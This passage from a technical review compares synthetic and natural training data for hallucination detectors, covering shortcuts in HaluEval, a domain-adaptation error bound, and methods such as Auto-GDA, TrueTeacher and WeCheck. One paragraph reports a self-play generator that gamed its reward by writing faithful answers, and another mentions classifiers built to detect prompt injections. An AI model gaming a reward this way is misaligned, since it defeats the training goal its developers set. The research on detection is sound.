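However, those 40 errors come from MedHallu, so they are not natural in the sense used here. Pandit and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B the question, the relevant passage and the correct answer, and prompted it to write a similar but wrong answer. They kept an answer if at least one of three other models chose it over the correct one, and they limited its length to within 10% of the correct answer's. If no attempt passed, they used the one most similar to the correct answer.

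A model given those instructions might well reverse the conclusion and leave everything else unchanged. So the comparison is between two kinds of synthetic error, a local edit and an answer written to be wrong as a whole. It shows that the generation method largely determines whether an error has clear boundaries, but it provides little evidence of how often a medical model's unprompted errors have them.

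The injected errors in MedHal-Loc are still useful as a minimum test, which one of the four methods tested on them failed. That method breaks a text into subject-relation-object triples and checks each one. Its detection F1, averaged over five medical datasets, was the second best of five, but the triple it ranked as most suspicious overlapped the error in 39% of cases, compared with 36% for a random triple. FAVA, a model trained to mark wrong spans, did much better overall but found only a third of the invented statements, compared with about two thirds of the altered relations. Chen and colleagues suggest that an invention is harder to locate because it replaces nothing in the original.

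A few dozen labelled outputs make it easy to check whether the shape of errors matters for a given system. Annotators can record how many errors each text contains, how long each span is, and which errors they cannot tie to a span. If the results differ greatly from the synthetic data, evaluating verdicts on whole claims is safer.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because of how the data was made. The HaluEval dataset has several. According to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026), the correct answers are on average 11.6 tokens shorter than the wrong ones, and picking the shortest candidate gives the right answer 95.9% of the time. People wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so vocabulary also predicts the label. A classifier that uses only how often each word appears in the answer, without the question or the source,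 has an AUROC of 0.966.

Overlap with the source is an especially unreliable cue because it can indicate an error in one dataset and a correct answer in another. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that HaluEval's wrong answers tend to share more words with the source than its correct ones do, in both question answering and dialogue, because the model wrote them to stay on topic. Utama and colleagues found that a detector trained on FactCC's data tended to treat overlap as a sign of correctness. They divided FactCC's human-labelled summaries into five groups by how closely they copied the article. In a group with heavy copying, the detector passed most of the summaries, including the wrong ones, and its balanced accuracy was close to 50%. A detector that learned its overlap rule from HaluEval would instead tend to flag faithful summaries that copy the article.

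In the same team's test with the source hidden, one classifier still labeled 82% of FactCC's examples correctly, but a much simpler one that averages the words' vectors and ignores their order was right only 60% of the time. The cues must therefore lie mostly in how the words fit together, as one would expect when a rule inserts a random name or a "not" into a finished sentence. On DocNLI, another synthetic dataset, the simpler classifier was right 70% of the time, so word choice reveals more there.

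A detector can rightly use a surface cue such as answer length if that cue is associated with errors in the target system. The cue is a shortcut when the association exists only in the training data. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that wrong answers also tend to be longer when a model is simply answering questions, although the study's labels came from a language model acting as judge.

*HalluPeer* includes a test of one kind of shortcut. The detector had learned only from errors that Qwen3-32B injected, so the team had two other models inject errors into the test reviews under the same instructions. These are the F1 scores for whole reviews, each from a detector trained on reviews from the same conference:

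| Model that injected the test errors | NeurIPS reviews | ICLR reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as in training | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 89.2 |

The scores barely change, which is good evidence that the detector does not depend on Qwen's own habits of phrasing. They do not support the team's broader conclusion that it doesn't exploit superficial cues at all, because in all three sets a model rewrote the sentences with errors and people wrote the rest. The detector could still rely on any trait that the three models share. The real reviews are better evidence, since no model had injected anything into them and the detector still flagged every review with an error and only 22% of the others. A stricter experiment would have a model paraphrase the correct sentences too.

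It is easy to test whether a detector relies on shortcuts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing any detector with naive classifiers that use simple features of the training set, and always training or tuning on one dataset and evaluating on another. Another test is to hide the source from the detector. If its accuracy hardly falls, it isn't checking faithfulness.

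### A bound on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a general limit on how much worse a classifier can do on data unlike its training data. They consider a family $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers, for example all the detectors one could get by setting the weights of a given network. Each classifier $h$ has an error rate on each of two distributions. For this topic, call them $\varepsilon_{\text{syn}}(h)$ on synthetic data and $\varepsilon_{\text{nat}}(h)$ on natural data. Then every $h$ in the family satisfies

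$$\varepsilon_{\text{nat}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{syn}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the error on synthetic data, which a held-out synthetic test estimates.

The second is half the divergence between the two distributions of inputs. It involves no labels, only disagreements between pairs of classifiers:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2\sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_{\text{syn}}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{\text{nat}}[h(x) \neq h'(x)]\right|.$$

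The supremum is determined by the pair of detectors whose rate of disagreement changes most from one distribution to the other. For example, one detector might flag long answers while another compares each answer with its source. On synthetic data where every wrong answer is long, the two give the same verdicts, so a developer can't use that data to tell which one they have. On natural outputs the two often disagree, so the divergence is large.

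The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on both distributions, $\min_{h}\,[\varepsilon_{\text{syn}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{nat}}(h)]$. If no classifier in the family can fit both sets of labels well, $\lambda$ is large and training on synthetic data is unreliable.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. On natural data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{nat}}(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ higher on natural data than on synthetic data. On synthetic data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{syn}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{syn}}(h^*)$.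 The two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

The five causes enter the bound in different places:

| Cause | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Different inputs and error types | the divergence |
| Different base rates | the divergence, since a different share of errors changes the mix of inputs |
| Different labelling rules | $\lambda$ |
| Different shapes | the divergence, and also $\lambda$ if the detector marks words and people mark them by another rule |
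| Shortcuts | a low synthetic error together with a high divergence |

A drop in the share of errors from 50% to 1.7% can by itself make half the divergence as high as 0.48, even if the erroneous texts and the correct texts each have the same distribution in both sets. Ben-David and colleagues also give a looser bound with a separate term for differences between the labelling rules. They expect that term to be small in practice, which is a risky assumption when one rule labels a text as an error whenever it has been edited.

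One can estimate the divergence from unlabelled text with a classifier trained to tell synthetic inputs from natural ones. If its error rate, averaged over the two kinds, is $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which ranges from 0 for a classifier at chance to 2 for a perfect one. Strictly, the bound requires the best classifier among those that label an input by whether two detectors disagree on it. Finding that classifier is usually intractable, so in practice one trains an ordinary classifier, which will underestimate the divergence if it is weak.

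The bound is often useless with realistic numbers. Suppose a detector has a 4% error rate on synthetic data, similar to Goyal and Durrett's, and a classifier can tell synthetic from natural inputs 90% of the time. Half the estimated divergence is then 0.8, so the bound guarantees only that the error on natural data is at most 84% plus $\lambda$. Even if $\lambda$ were zero, the classifier's accuracy would have to be below 58% to guarantee an error below 20%. The full theorem also adds a term for the limited number of unlabelled examples, which grows with the complexity of the family. At a complexity (VC dimension) of one million, which is modest for a neural network, that term alone stays above 1 unless there are over 600 million examples from each distribution.

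A high bound doesn't mean a detector will fail, either, because the bound allows for the worst pair of classifiers in the family and the detector may do much better. The term $\lambda$ can't be estimated from unlabelled text, because it depends on how people would label the natural outputs. So a developer who finds a low divergence may still have trained on the wrong definition of an error.

Finally, the bound concerns plain error rates, which count missed errors and false alarms equally. On the 1,161 peer reviews, the fine-tuned detector had an error rate of 21.7%, while a detector that flagged none of them would have had one of 1.7%.

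## Fitting synthetic errors to one system without labels

A team that wants to check one chatbot or summarizer usually has plenty of its outputs but no labels for them. These outputs show the length, tone, format and topics of the system's text, although they can't reveal conflicts between labelling rules. Several methods use the outputs to make synthetic errors look more like the system's text.

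### Rewriting the system's own responses

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (Zhang, Gangal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the target system's responses, whereas many of the pipelines described so far start from text that people wrote. GPT-4 is given the source, the conversation so far and one response, and is asked to edit the response in two ways. One edit should make it unfaithful by changing a detail, and the other should make it fully supported. Both should keep the length and style. The prompt doesn't list types of error.

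Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the tram line with "Mayor Keller plans to open it in 2027, to the delight of residents." The article contains nothing about residents. A faithful rewrite would drop the last phrase, and an unfaithful one might end with "two years after building began" (the real gap is three years). The detector can't tell the two apart by recognizing machine-written prose, because the same editor produced both from the same response.

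The team had GPT-4 write the chatbot's responses on OpenDialKG, a collection of conversations based on facts from a database. They rewrote 2,000 responses for training, hired crowdworkers to label 402 others, and tested on the 312 with confident labels. The detector was T5-base, which has 223 million parameters.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, rewritten responses | 0.762 | 0.20 |
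| T5-base, HaluEval's errors | 0.702 | 0.20 |
| SCALE (ready-made NLI detector) | 0.687 | 0.22 |
| T5-base, entity changes in human replies (FADE) | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| G-Eval (prompted GPT-4) | 0.608 | 2.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 0.579 | 0.93 |

A synthetic response cost less than a cent, compared with 20 cents for a human label. But GPT-4 was both the target system and the editor, which is the easiest case for matching style. On BEGIN, a dataset of responses from four other dialogue systems, the method scored 0.473, compared with 0.459 for a detector trained on a system's responses to deliberately altered sources.

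Many of the labels were also wrong. When people checked 100 of the original responses, 41 were faithful. Of the 100 rewrites meant to be faithful, only 51 were, because GPT-4 fixed just 11 of the 59 unfaithful responses and made one faithful response unfaithful. Of the 100 rewrites meant to be unfaithful, five were faithful. In a training set with equal numbers of both, about 27% of the labels would be wrong, nearly all of them on unfaithful responses labeled faithful. The repairs still helped, since macro-F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.683 when the unedited responses were used as the faithful examples.

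### Error patterns and style guidelines

In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) put the style of correct responses into written instructions. A language model reads batches of these responses, lists features such as tone and length, and merges the lists into a short set of guidelines. The developer adds descriptions of the errors that matter for the task, with an example of each. The three error patterns in the study were inconsistent entities, irrelevant content and nonsensical replies. A generator then writes three candidates for each pattern, and a judge model keeps the one that scores highest for being both wrong and plausible.

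The team measured how close the synthetic errors were to the correct responses in three ways. Two used embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. One compared the center and spread of the two sets of vectors, and the other compared only their centers. The third measure compared how steeply word frequencies fall from common to rare words. On OpenDialKG, the average distance was 0.256 for the team's errors, 0.291 without the style guidelines, and 0.362 for HaluEval's method. The team's errors were also the closest on two other dialogue collections.

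These distances help spot shortcuts, because errors written like correct responses are harder to recognize by style alone. But the comparison includes no natural errors, so a small distance doesn't show that the synthetic errors resemble the errors a deployed system makes.

The team also trained detectors on reduced versions of the data and tested them on errors from the full method. Across the three collections, F1 averaged 0.938 with both components, 0.930 without the style guidelines and 0.856 without the error patterns. The error patterns were bound to help, since the test errors followed the same three patterns. The choice of patterns also made a large difference. When the team left inconsistent entities out of the OpenDialKG training data, F1 on those errors fell from 0.858 to 0.451.

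Six models generated errors. A detector trained on one model's errors had an F1 of 0.846 on errors from the other models. Training on a mixture of errors from several models, of the same total size, raised this to 0.878 and made the scores less variable, but slightly lowered F1 on errors from the model that had supplied the original training set. So each generator evidently left its own traces in the text, whereas changing the generator had hardly mattered in *HalluPeer*.

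All of these tests used synthetic errors. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns may not cover the errors that occur in production, and that using equal numbers of each pattern is unrealistic.

### How Auto-GDA generates and scores claims

*Auto-GDA* (Leemann, Petridis and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) adapts an existing small detector to a target system. It uses the system's outputs both as examples for the generator and as a standard for choosing among the generator's claims. It also uses a teacher, a second model that estimates how likely it is that a source supports a claim. Training needs no labels, but tuning the settings requires a small labelled set (as few as 30 examples).

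For each source $e$, the program randomly draws labels, "supported" or "unsupported" with equal probability, and has a language model write a claim for each label. The prompt includes up to four of the system's real claims about that source, a warning that some may be wrong, and an instruction to copy their style, length and wording. The teacher $T$ then gives each claim $c$ a certainty score $r(e,c) = T(e,c)$, an estimate of the probability that the source supports it.

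Next, the program makes twelve variants of each claim to increase diversity. It hides a fifth of the words and has a language model fill the gap (six variants), paraphrases the whole claim (three), or deletes a sentence (three). A variant $c'$ keeps its parent's label, but any rewrite may have changed the meaning. The teacher therefore compares the variant with its parent, which is easier than comparing it with a long source, and the program updates the score:

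$$r(e,c') = r(e,c)\,T(c,c') + \bigl(1-r(e,c)\bigr)\bigl(1-T(c,c')\bigr).$$

Suppose "Keller plans to open the line in 2027" has a score of 0.9, and the teacher is 95% sure that a paraphrase follows from it. The paraphrase gets $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$. Subtracting one half from both sides gives a simpler form:

$$r(e,c') - \tfrac12 = \bigl(2T(c,c')-1\bigr)\bigl(r(e,c)-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

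At 95%, each rewrite brings the score a tenth of the way towards one half, where it carries no information about the label.

The reasoning behind the rule holds only for supported claims. Anything that follows from a supported claim is also supported, but a supported claim can follow from an unsupported one. For example, "Keller will open the line in 2027. Residents protested." is unsupported because of its second sentence. If the program deletes that sentence, the remaining claim is supported. But it still follows from its parent, so $T(c,c')$ is close to 1 and the claim keeps its parent's low score and "unsupported" label.

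The opposite mistake can happen when one invented claim replaces another. The new claim doesn't follow from the old one, so with $r = 0.05$ and $T = 0.1$ the rule gives it a score of 0.86, even though it is just as unsupported as the old one. This matters less because the next step will usually discard a claim whose score contradicts its label. The wrong labels from deletion are not discarded, but they can't have been very damaging, because in a comparison of the three kinds of variant, sentence deletion alone raised the average AUROC from 0.818 to 0.833.

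### How Auto-GDA selects claims

From the enlarged pool, the program keeps the set $Q$ of $K$ claims that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \sum_{i \in Q}\Bigl[\,\lVert \psi(\hat c_i) - \psi(c_{\min,i})\rVert^2 + \lambda_d\,\mathrm{LDiv}(r_i,\hat y_i) - \lambda_u\,U_f(\hat c_i,\hat y_i)\Bigr].$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is a synthetic claim, $\hat y_i$ its label and $r_i$ its certainty score. The weights $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_u$ are among the settings that need tuning.

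- **Distance.** The function $\psi$ turns a claim into an embedding, and $c_{\min,i}$ is the nearest real claim by the target system about the same source. The term is small if the synthetic claim resembles something the system wrote.
- **Label correctness.** $\mathrm{LDiv}$ penalizes claims whose score casts doubt on their label. For a claim labelled "supported" with a score of at least one half, the paper's formula simplifies to $(1-r)/r$, the odds that the label is wrong. The penalty is 0 at $r = 1$, 0.16 at $r = 0.86$ and 1 at $r = 0.5$. For "unsupported" claims the fraction is inverted.
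- **Utility.** $U_f$ is the detector's cross-entropy loss, which is high when the detector gives the label a low probability. Subtracting it favours claims that the detector currently gets wrong. A mislabelled claim also looks useful by this measure, so the term depends on the label penalty to keep such claims out.

Leemann and colleagues derive this sum from a distribution-matching objective. They want the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the synthetic and target distributions to be small, where a divergence of 0 means that the two are identical. The divergence splits into two parts:

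$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_Q(c,y)\,\|\,p_t(c,y)\bigr) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_Q(c)\,\|\,p_t(c)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_Q}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_Q(y|c)\,\|\,p_t(y|c)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first part compares only the text. If the target density falls with the squared distance to the nearest real claim, and the synthetic density consists of very narrow peaks at the chosen claims, this part reduces to the distance term plus a constant. The second part compares the labels. The target outputs have no labels, so the teacher's certainty replaces them.

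Each claim now contributes to the sum separately, so the program can rank the claims and keep the best $K$ (4 to 32 per source). This is fast, but it weakens the match between distributions. No term compares the chosen claims with one another, so several near-copies of one real claim can score as well as a set that covers all the real claims.

### Results on human-labelled outputs

The main experiments adapted DeBERTa, a small model trained on general NLI data. RAGTruth supplied summaries and answers, LFQA-Verification long answers, and SummEdits summaries from fields such as law and sales. These are the AUROCs on human-labelled test sets:

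| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth answers | LFQA-Verification | SummEdits | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted DeBERTa | 0.782 | 0.530 | 0.645 | 0.876 | 0.708 |
| Best classical adaptation (DAPT) | 0.746 | 0.703 | 0.813 | 0.837 | 0.775 |
| Generated claims, no variants or selection | 0.799 | 0.826 | 0.934 | 0.872 | 0.858 |
| Teacher | 0.805 | 0.854 | 0.904 | 0.894 | 0.864 |
| Auto-GDA | 0.837 | 0.867 | 0.925 | 0.883 | 0.878 |
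| Training on human labels | 0.842 | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.885 |

The adapted detector beat its teacher on three of the four tests. On average it came within half a point of GPT-4o (0.883), which took almost ten times as long per claim.

Leemann and colleagues calculate that Auto-GDA closes, on average, 96% of the gap between the unadapted detector and one trained on human labels. The share varies widely, from 32% on SummEdits, where the gap was already small, to 106% on LFQA-Verification, whose test set has just 65 claims. It is 92% on RAGTruth summaries and 94% on RAGTruth answers.

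The 96% is measured from a detector trained on general NLI data, so it is also not the share of a synthetic-to-natural gap. That detector was barely better than chance on RAGTruth answers, where each source is a prompt that combines a question with several passages. Much of the gain on RAGTruth probably comes from adapting to this format. DAPT, which only trains the model to fill in hidden words in target text before ordinary NLI training, raised the score from 0.530 to 0.703.

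Generating claims from a few examples alone closed 84% of the gap. Adding variants at random lowered the mean AUROC to 0.835, and selection then raised it to 0.878. Generating eight times as many claims without selection lowered the mean from 0.856 to 0.841, perhaps because the model began to repeat itself.

The label term seems to have mattered most in selection. Used alone, it gave AUROCs 0.001 to 0.017 below the full objective, compared with 0.006 to 0.071 below for distance alone. Utility alone did well on three tests but fell to 0.587 on the fourth, which would be consistent with it selecting examples with wrong labels. These results suggest that having the right label matters more than resembling the target system's text, although the RAGTruth figures come from single runs.

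The choice of teacher mattered too. The mean was 0.865 with GPT-4o as the teacher and 0.863 with DeBERTa as its own teacher, both hardly better than using the generated claims without selection. Training on real outputs labelled by GPT-4o, without any synthetic claims, gave a similar mean of 0.862.

Classical adaptation methods try to make the detector less sensitive to differences between domains. Deep CORAL, for example, aligns the covariances of the model's internal representations. In a separate test on RAGTruth, ordinary training on synthetic claims gave an AUROC of 0.844. Adding CORAL lowered it to 0.728, and training the model to remove information about a claim's domain from its representations lowered it to 0.746. Leemann and colleagues suggest that this is because a tiny change in a claim can flip its label. A method that makes the detector less sensitive to differences between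 texts may also make it less sensitive to a change from 2027 to 2028.

### Generators with an opponent

Auto-GDA measures resemblance with a fixed formula. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) instead uses a language model as a discriminator. Given one real and one synthetic text, the discriminator predicts which is real and explains its prediction. An optimizer, also a language model, uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt so that the next batch is harder to tell from real text.

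They tested the method on two financial applications at JPMorgan that needed classifiers to detect off-topic questions and prompt injections (attempts to override a system's instructions). Neither task involves faithfulness. The test set consisted of real queries labelled by people. A model with one billion parameters reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 on prompt injections, compared with 0.86 when its training data came from a single unoptimized prompt. For off-topic questions, the scores were 0.66 and 0.45. The better off-topic classifier had an accuracy of 76%, slightly below the 77% that passing every query would have given.

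A failure during development is more relevant to faithfulness. The real examples were all harmless queries, while the synthetic ones were all violations. When the team let the discriminator's prompt change along with the generator's, the discriminator began separating safe queries from harmful ones instead of judging their language. The team therefore froze the discriminator's prompt, which tells it to judge only the language.

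A faithfulness version would face the same problem. If most real outputs are faithful and all synthetic ones are unfaithful, the discriminator can best tell them apart by checking them against the source, and the generator can most easily fool it by writing something faithful.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that earns more reward the less often a detector catches its errors. Without further checks, the generator learned to write faithful answers, and none of the ten responses that the team inspected contained an error. The final version rewards a response only if it lacks the known correct answer or contains a name that appears in neither the source nor the question. Nine of ten inspected responses then had errors.

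The method's detector first trains on human-labelled data from RAGTruth, so the method is not label-free. It also targets difficult errors rather than realistic ones. Training on the difficult errors still improved results on LLM-AggreFact's human-labelled tests, where two rounds raised a 4-billion-parameter detector's macro-F1 from 82.5 to 84.4. When the generator was frozen, the score rose to 83.3 after the first round but fell to 73.6 after the second. Errors can evidently be good training material without imitating a particular system, at least if they stay difficult as the detector improves.

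*SCOPE* (2025) tries to make errors arise more naturally. The target model, which is given the source, writes each text together with its pretrained version, which isn't. The pretrained version contributes fluent content that the source may not support. This resembles one likely cause of natural errors, in which a model falls back on its general knowledge. However, *SCOPE* uses the texts to train the target model to be more faithful, so they have not yet been shown to work as training data for a detector.

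### Whether similar text has similar errors

Auto-GDA explicitly assumes covariate shift, with the same labelling rule in both domains. Leemann and colleagues justify this by arguing that entailment doesn't change between domains. That is fair if everyone applies the same definition of support, but the synthetic labels come from instructions and a teacher model, while the test labels come from people.

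The assumption clearly failed for the rewritten dialogue responses marked "faithful", almost half of which contained errors. Auto-GDA handles wrong labels better. In a test on LFQA-Verification with half of the initial labels flipped, only 10% of the claims it selected came from flipped examples, and AUROC fell by just 0.011. But the filter removes labels that conflict with the teacher model's predictions, so it can't correct the teacher's systematic errors. For example, if the teacher treats six green jackets as evidence of six Masters wins and the annotators don't, the filter will favour the teacher's label on every claim of this kind. Auto-GDA's results were close to those from training on human labels, which suggests that such disagreements were uncommon in these four tests, or at least had little effect on the ranking that AUROC measures.

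A more basic problem is that unlabelled outputs contain little information about errors when errors are rare. If $\pi$ is the base rate, the distribution of the system's claims is

$$p(c) = \pi\,p_{\text{error}}(c) + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{faithful}}(c).$$

Two systems could have the same faithful outputs and the same error rate of 6%, but make completely different errors. Their overall distributions would differ by at most 6% in total variation, so even an ideal classifier that sees one output, equally likely to come from either system, could name the right system at most 53% of the time. A generator that matches a system's overall distribution therefore mostly imitates faithful text. It gets very little guidance on which errors to make, and none on how often to make them. Auto-GDA draws half of its labels as "unsupported", although *SHAM-Bench* found that detectors tend to reproduce the error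 rate of their training data.

Embeddings may not help much either. According to *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), a detector based on embedding similarity had a false-alarm rate of 0% on a dataset where the wrong answers came from other questions, but 100% on HaluEval, where wrong answers stay on topic. If making a claim false barely changes its embedding, a synthetic error can be close to real outputs in embedding space even when it is unrealistic.

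The most direct comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who sorted the chatbot's own errors and three kinds of synthetic errors into the same six categories. These are the largest differences:

| Kind of error | Chatbot's own errors | Rewritten responses | HaluEval | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an attribute to an entity | 54% | 53% | 44% | 16% |
| Adds a new entity | 5% | 16% | 37% | 68% |
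| Fits none of the other categories | 31% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| KL divergence from the chatbot's errors | – | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.53 |

Rewriting the chatbot's own responses brought the synthetic errors closer to its natural ones and reproduced the most common category almost exactly. But it largely missed the errors that fit no category, which made up nearly a third of the chatbot's natural errors. The team could see this only by comparing the synthetic errors with labelled natural ones.

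Comparing synthetic errors with real ones requires a fair number of real errors. *HALLMARK* compared the title length, author count and year of synthetic and real citation errors, and found no significant difference for six of nine error types. But it had only about 5 to 20 real errors per type, and it warns that the result could mean either that the errors are similar or that there was too little data to detect a difference.

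## Real outputs labelled by another model

A team can collect real model outputs instead of imitating a system's errors, and have another model decide which outputs contain errors. The errors are then real, but the labels are less certain because the labelling model has to find errors that nobody planted, which is the same task the detector is supposed to learn. As in Auto-GDA, the labelling model is the teacher and the detector trained on its labels is the student.

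### One large model as the teacher

*TrueTeacher* (Gekhman et al., 2023) trained five summarizers of different sizes on XSum and used each to summarize articles from CNN/DailyMail. FLAN-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each summary could be inferred from its article. This produced about 1.4 million labelled summaries.

The errors are natural, although the team included weak models to make them more varied. FLAN-PaLM rejected 68% of the smallest model's summaries and 14% of the largest model's. In one rejected summary, a firefighter has rescued a truck that sank in Los Angeles, "causing extensive flooding". In the article, the flooding came first, and a fire engine that went to the area sank into a sinkhole. FactCC's rules could not have produced this reversal of cause and effect.

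The same team compared this data directly with corruption-based data. They trained an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5 on 100,000 examples from each method, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles. FactEdit is the data that Balachandran and colleagues made from low-ranked candidates, and ANLI is a human-written inference dataset that served as the baseline. These are the AUROCs on human-labelled summaries from TRUE, a collection of test sets:

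| Training data | CNN/DailyMail tests | XSum tests | All summary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.811 | 0.850 | 0.820 |
| FactCC | 0.812 | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| FactEdit | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.742 |
| Falsesum | 0.872 | 0.697 | 0.780 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.852 |
| Falsesum and ANLI | 0.878 | 0.754 | 0.808 |
| TrueTeacher and ANLI | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.864 |

On CNN/DailyMail, Falsesum's corrupted summaries were as useful for training as real ones. TrueTeacher's lead comes from XSum, where training with any of the three corruption methods in the table produced a far worse detector than training on ANLI alone.

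Gekhman and colleagues call the XSum tests out-of-domain because the training articles came from elsewhere, but their summarizers were trained on XSum, so the training summaries probably shared its style. None of the corrupted data had this advantage. Some of the lead on XSum may therefore come from matching the style of the test summaries. A team can easily arrange such a match when it can choose the models that generate its training data.

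Trained on the full dataset and ANLI, the student reached an AUROC of 0.878 across all summary tests. The same model scored 0.827 without TrueTeacher data, and FLAN-PaLM, which has about fifty times as many parameters, scored 0.849. The TrueTeacher paper suggests that the student benefits from specializing in one task and from training on the kind of text it will judge.

### Several weak detectors as the teacher

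A team without a strong teacher model can combine several weak ones. In *WeCheck*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) collected real summaries and dialogue replies, added existing paraphrase pairs, and scored everything with three detectors. One generates questions and compares the answers, another applies an NLI model sentence by sentence, and the third is an NLI model that processes the whole text at once. Each detector labels an example "supported" if its score is high enough, "unsupported" if it is low enough, and otherwise gives no label.

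A labelling model then estimates how often each detector is right. It needs no human labels, because it can work this out from how often the detectors agree. If two detectors make independent mistakes and are right with probabilities $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, they agree with probability

$$\alpha_1\alpha_2 + (1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2).$$

Three detectors give three such equations, which is enough to solve for three accuracies if all the detectors are better than chance. The model treats both labels as equally likely in advance, so the odds that a claim is supported are

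$$\prod_{i \in S}\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\;\prod_{i \in U}\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i},$$

where $S$ is the set of detectors that voted "supported" and $U$ the set that voted "unsupported".

Suppose two detectors with 80% accuracy vote "supported" and one with 70% accuracy votes "unsupported". The odds of "supported" are $4 \times 4 \times 3/7$, or about 6.9 to 1, a probability of 87%. That probability is too high if the first two detectors tend to make the same mistakes. If one always copied the other, its vote would add nothing and the probability would be 63%. Shared mistakes also increase agreement, so the model would overestimate both detectors' accuracy. Wu and colleagues assume independence because their detectors learned from different resources, but two of the three are NLI models.

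The student, a DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters, trained first on human-labelled NLI data and then on the new labels. To limit the effect of noise in the new labels, the program discarded claims whose estimated probability was near the middle, and the student learned to predict the remaining probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

On nine human-labelled datasets from TRUE, the student's average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.800 to 0.814 for its three teachers and 0.667 for FactCC. FactCC is a smaller model that was not trained on NLI data, so the fairer baseline is the student's DeBERTa model after NLI training alone, which scored 0.803. The improvement was largest on a set of XSum summaries, where the student scored 0.830 and no teacher exceeded 0.735.

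The labelling model contributed little. A student trained on a simple average of the three scores reached 0.839, and one trained on a majority vote reached 0.838. Using hard labels lowered performance by only 0.002. NLI training mattered far more, since without it the average fell to 0.685. Weak labels on real outputs were evidently useful for adapting a detector that could already do the task, but not for training one from scratch.

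### Answers written without the passage

Two recent datasets use question answering and get more errors by withholding information. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) describes PsiloQA. GPT-4o wrote its questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages, and 24 models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer and marked the words that didn't fit. The training set has 63,792 answers, and the team puts the cost of labelling at $535, or less than a cent per answer.

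The PsiloQA paper calls these errors natural because nobody inserted them. A year later, Belikova and Rykov, who had both worked on PsiloQA, classed them as semi-natural. Their label seems right for faithfulness, because the answering model never saw the passage that the detector checks its answers against. Its errors come from faulty memory rather than from misreading a source.

Three annotators marked 100 of the English answers. GPT-4o's marks overlapped with theirs by 71%, while pairs of annotators overlapped by 77% on average. Overlap is the number of characters that both sides marked, divided by the number that either marked. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 71% is GPT-4o's overlap with everything that any of the three annotators marked. The check didn't cover the other 13 languages.

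In one comparison, PsiloQA's machine labels produced a better detector than human labels. When a small multilingual model was trained on PsiloQA's English part, the errors it marked in Mu-SHROOM overlapped with those people marked by 59%, compared with 40% when it was trained on the human-labelled question-answering part of RAGTruth. However, PsiloQA has over four times as many English examples, and its answers came from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's. On FAVA-Bench, another benchmark, both training sets gave an overlap of about 14%. The comparison also leaves out RAGTruth's own test set, where the answering models had a source.

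To build RAGognize, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, took facts from Wikipedia too recent for the answering models to have learned. For each question, the prompt either included the passage with the answer or contained only similar but irrelevant passages. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote 18,492 responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported words. Ridder and colleagues call all the errors natural. By Belikova and Rykov's definition, errors in the half without the needed passage are semi-natural, while those in the other half are closer to natural, although some questions contain misleading cues.

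Withholding the passage induces errors only in models that guess instead of declining to answer. Llama 2 7B, one of the four models that contributed to the dataset, made errors in 43% of its responses with the passage and 71% without it. The newer Qwen3-4B, which was not one of the four, made errors in 8% with the passage and 3% without it. For a target system like Qwen3-4B, half of the dataset over-represents a rare failure.

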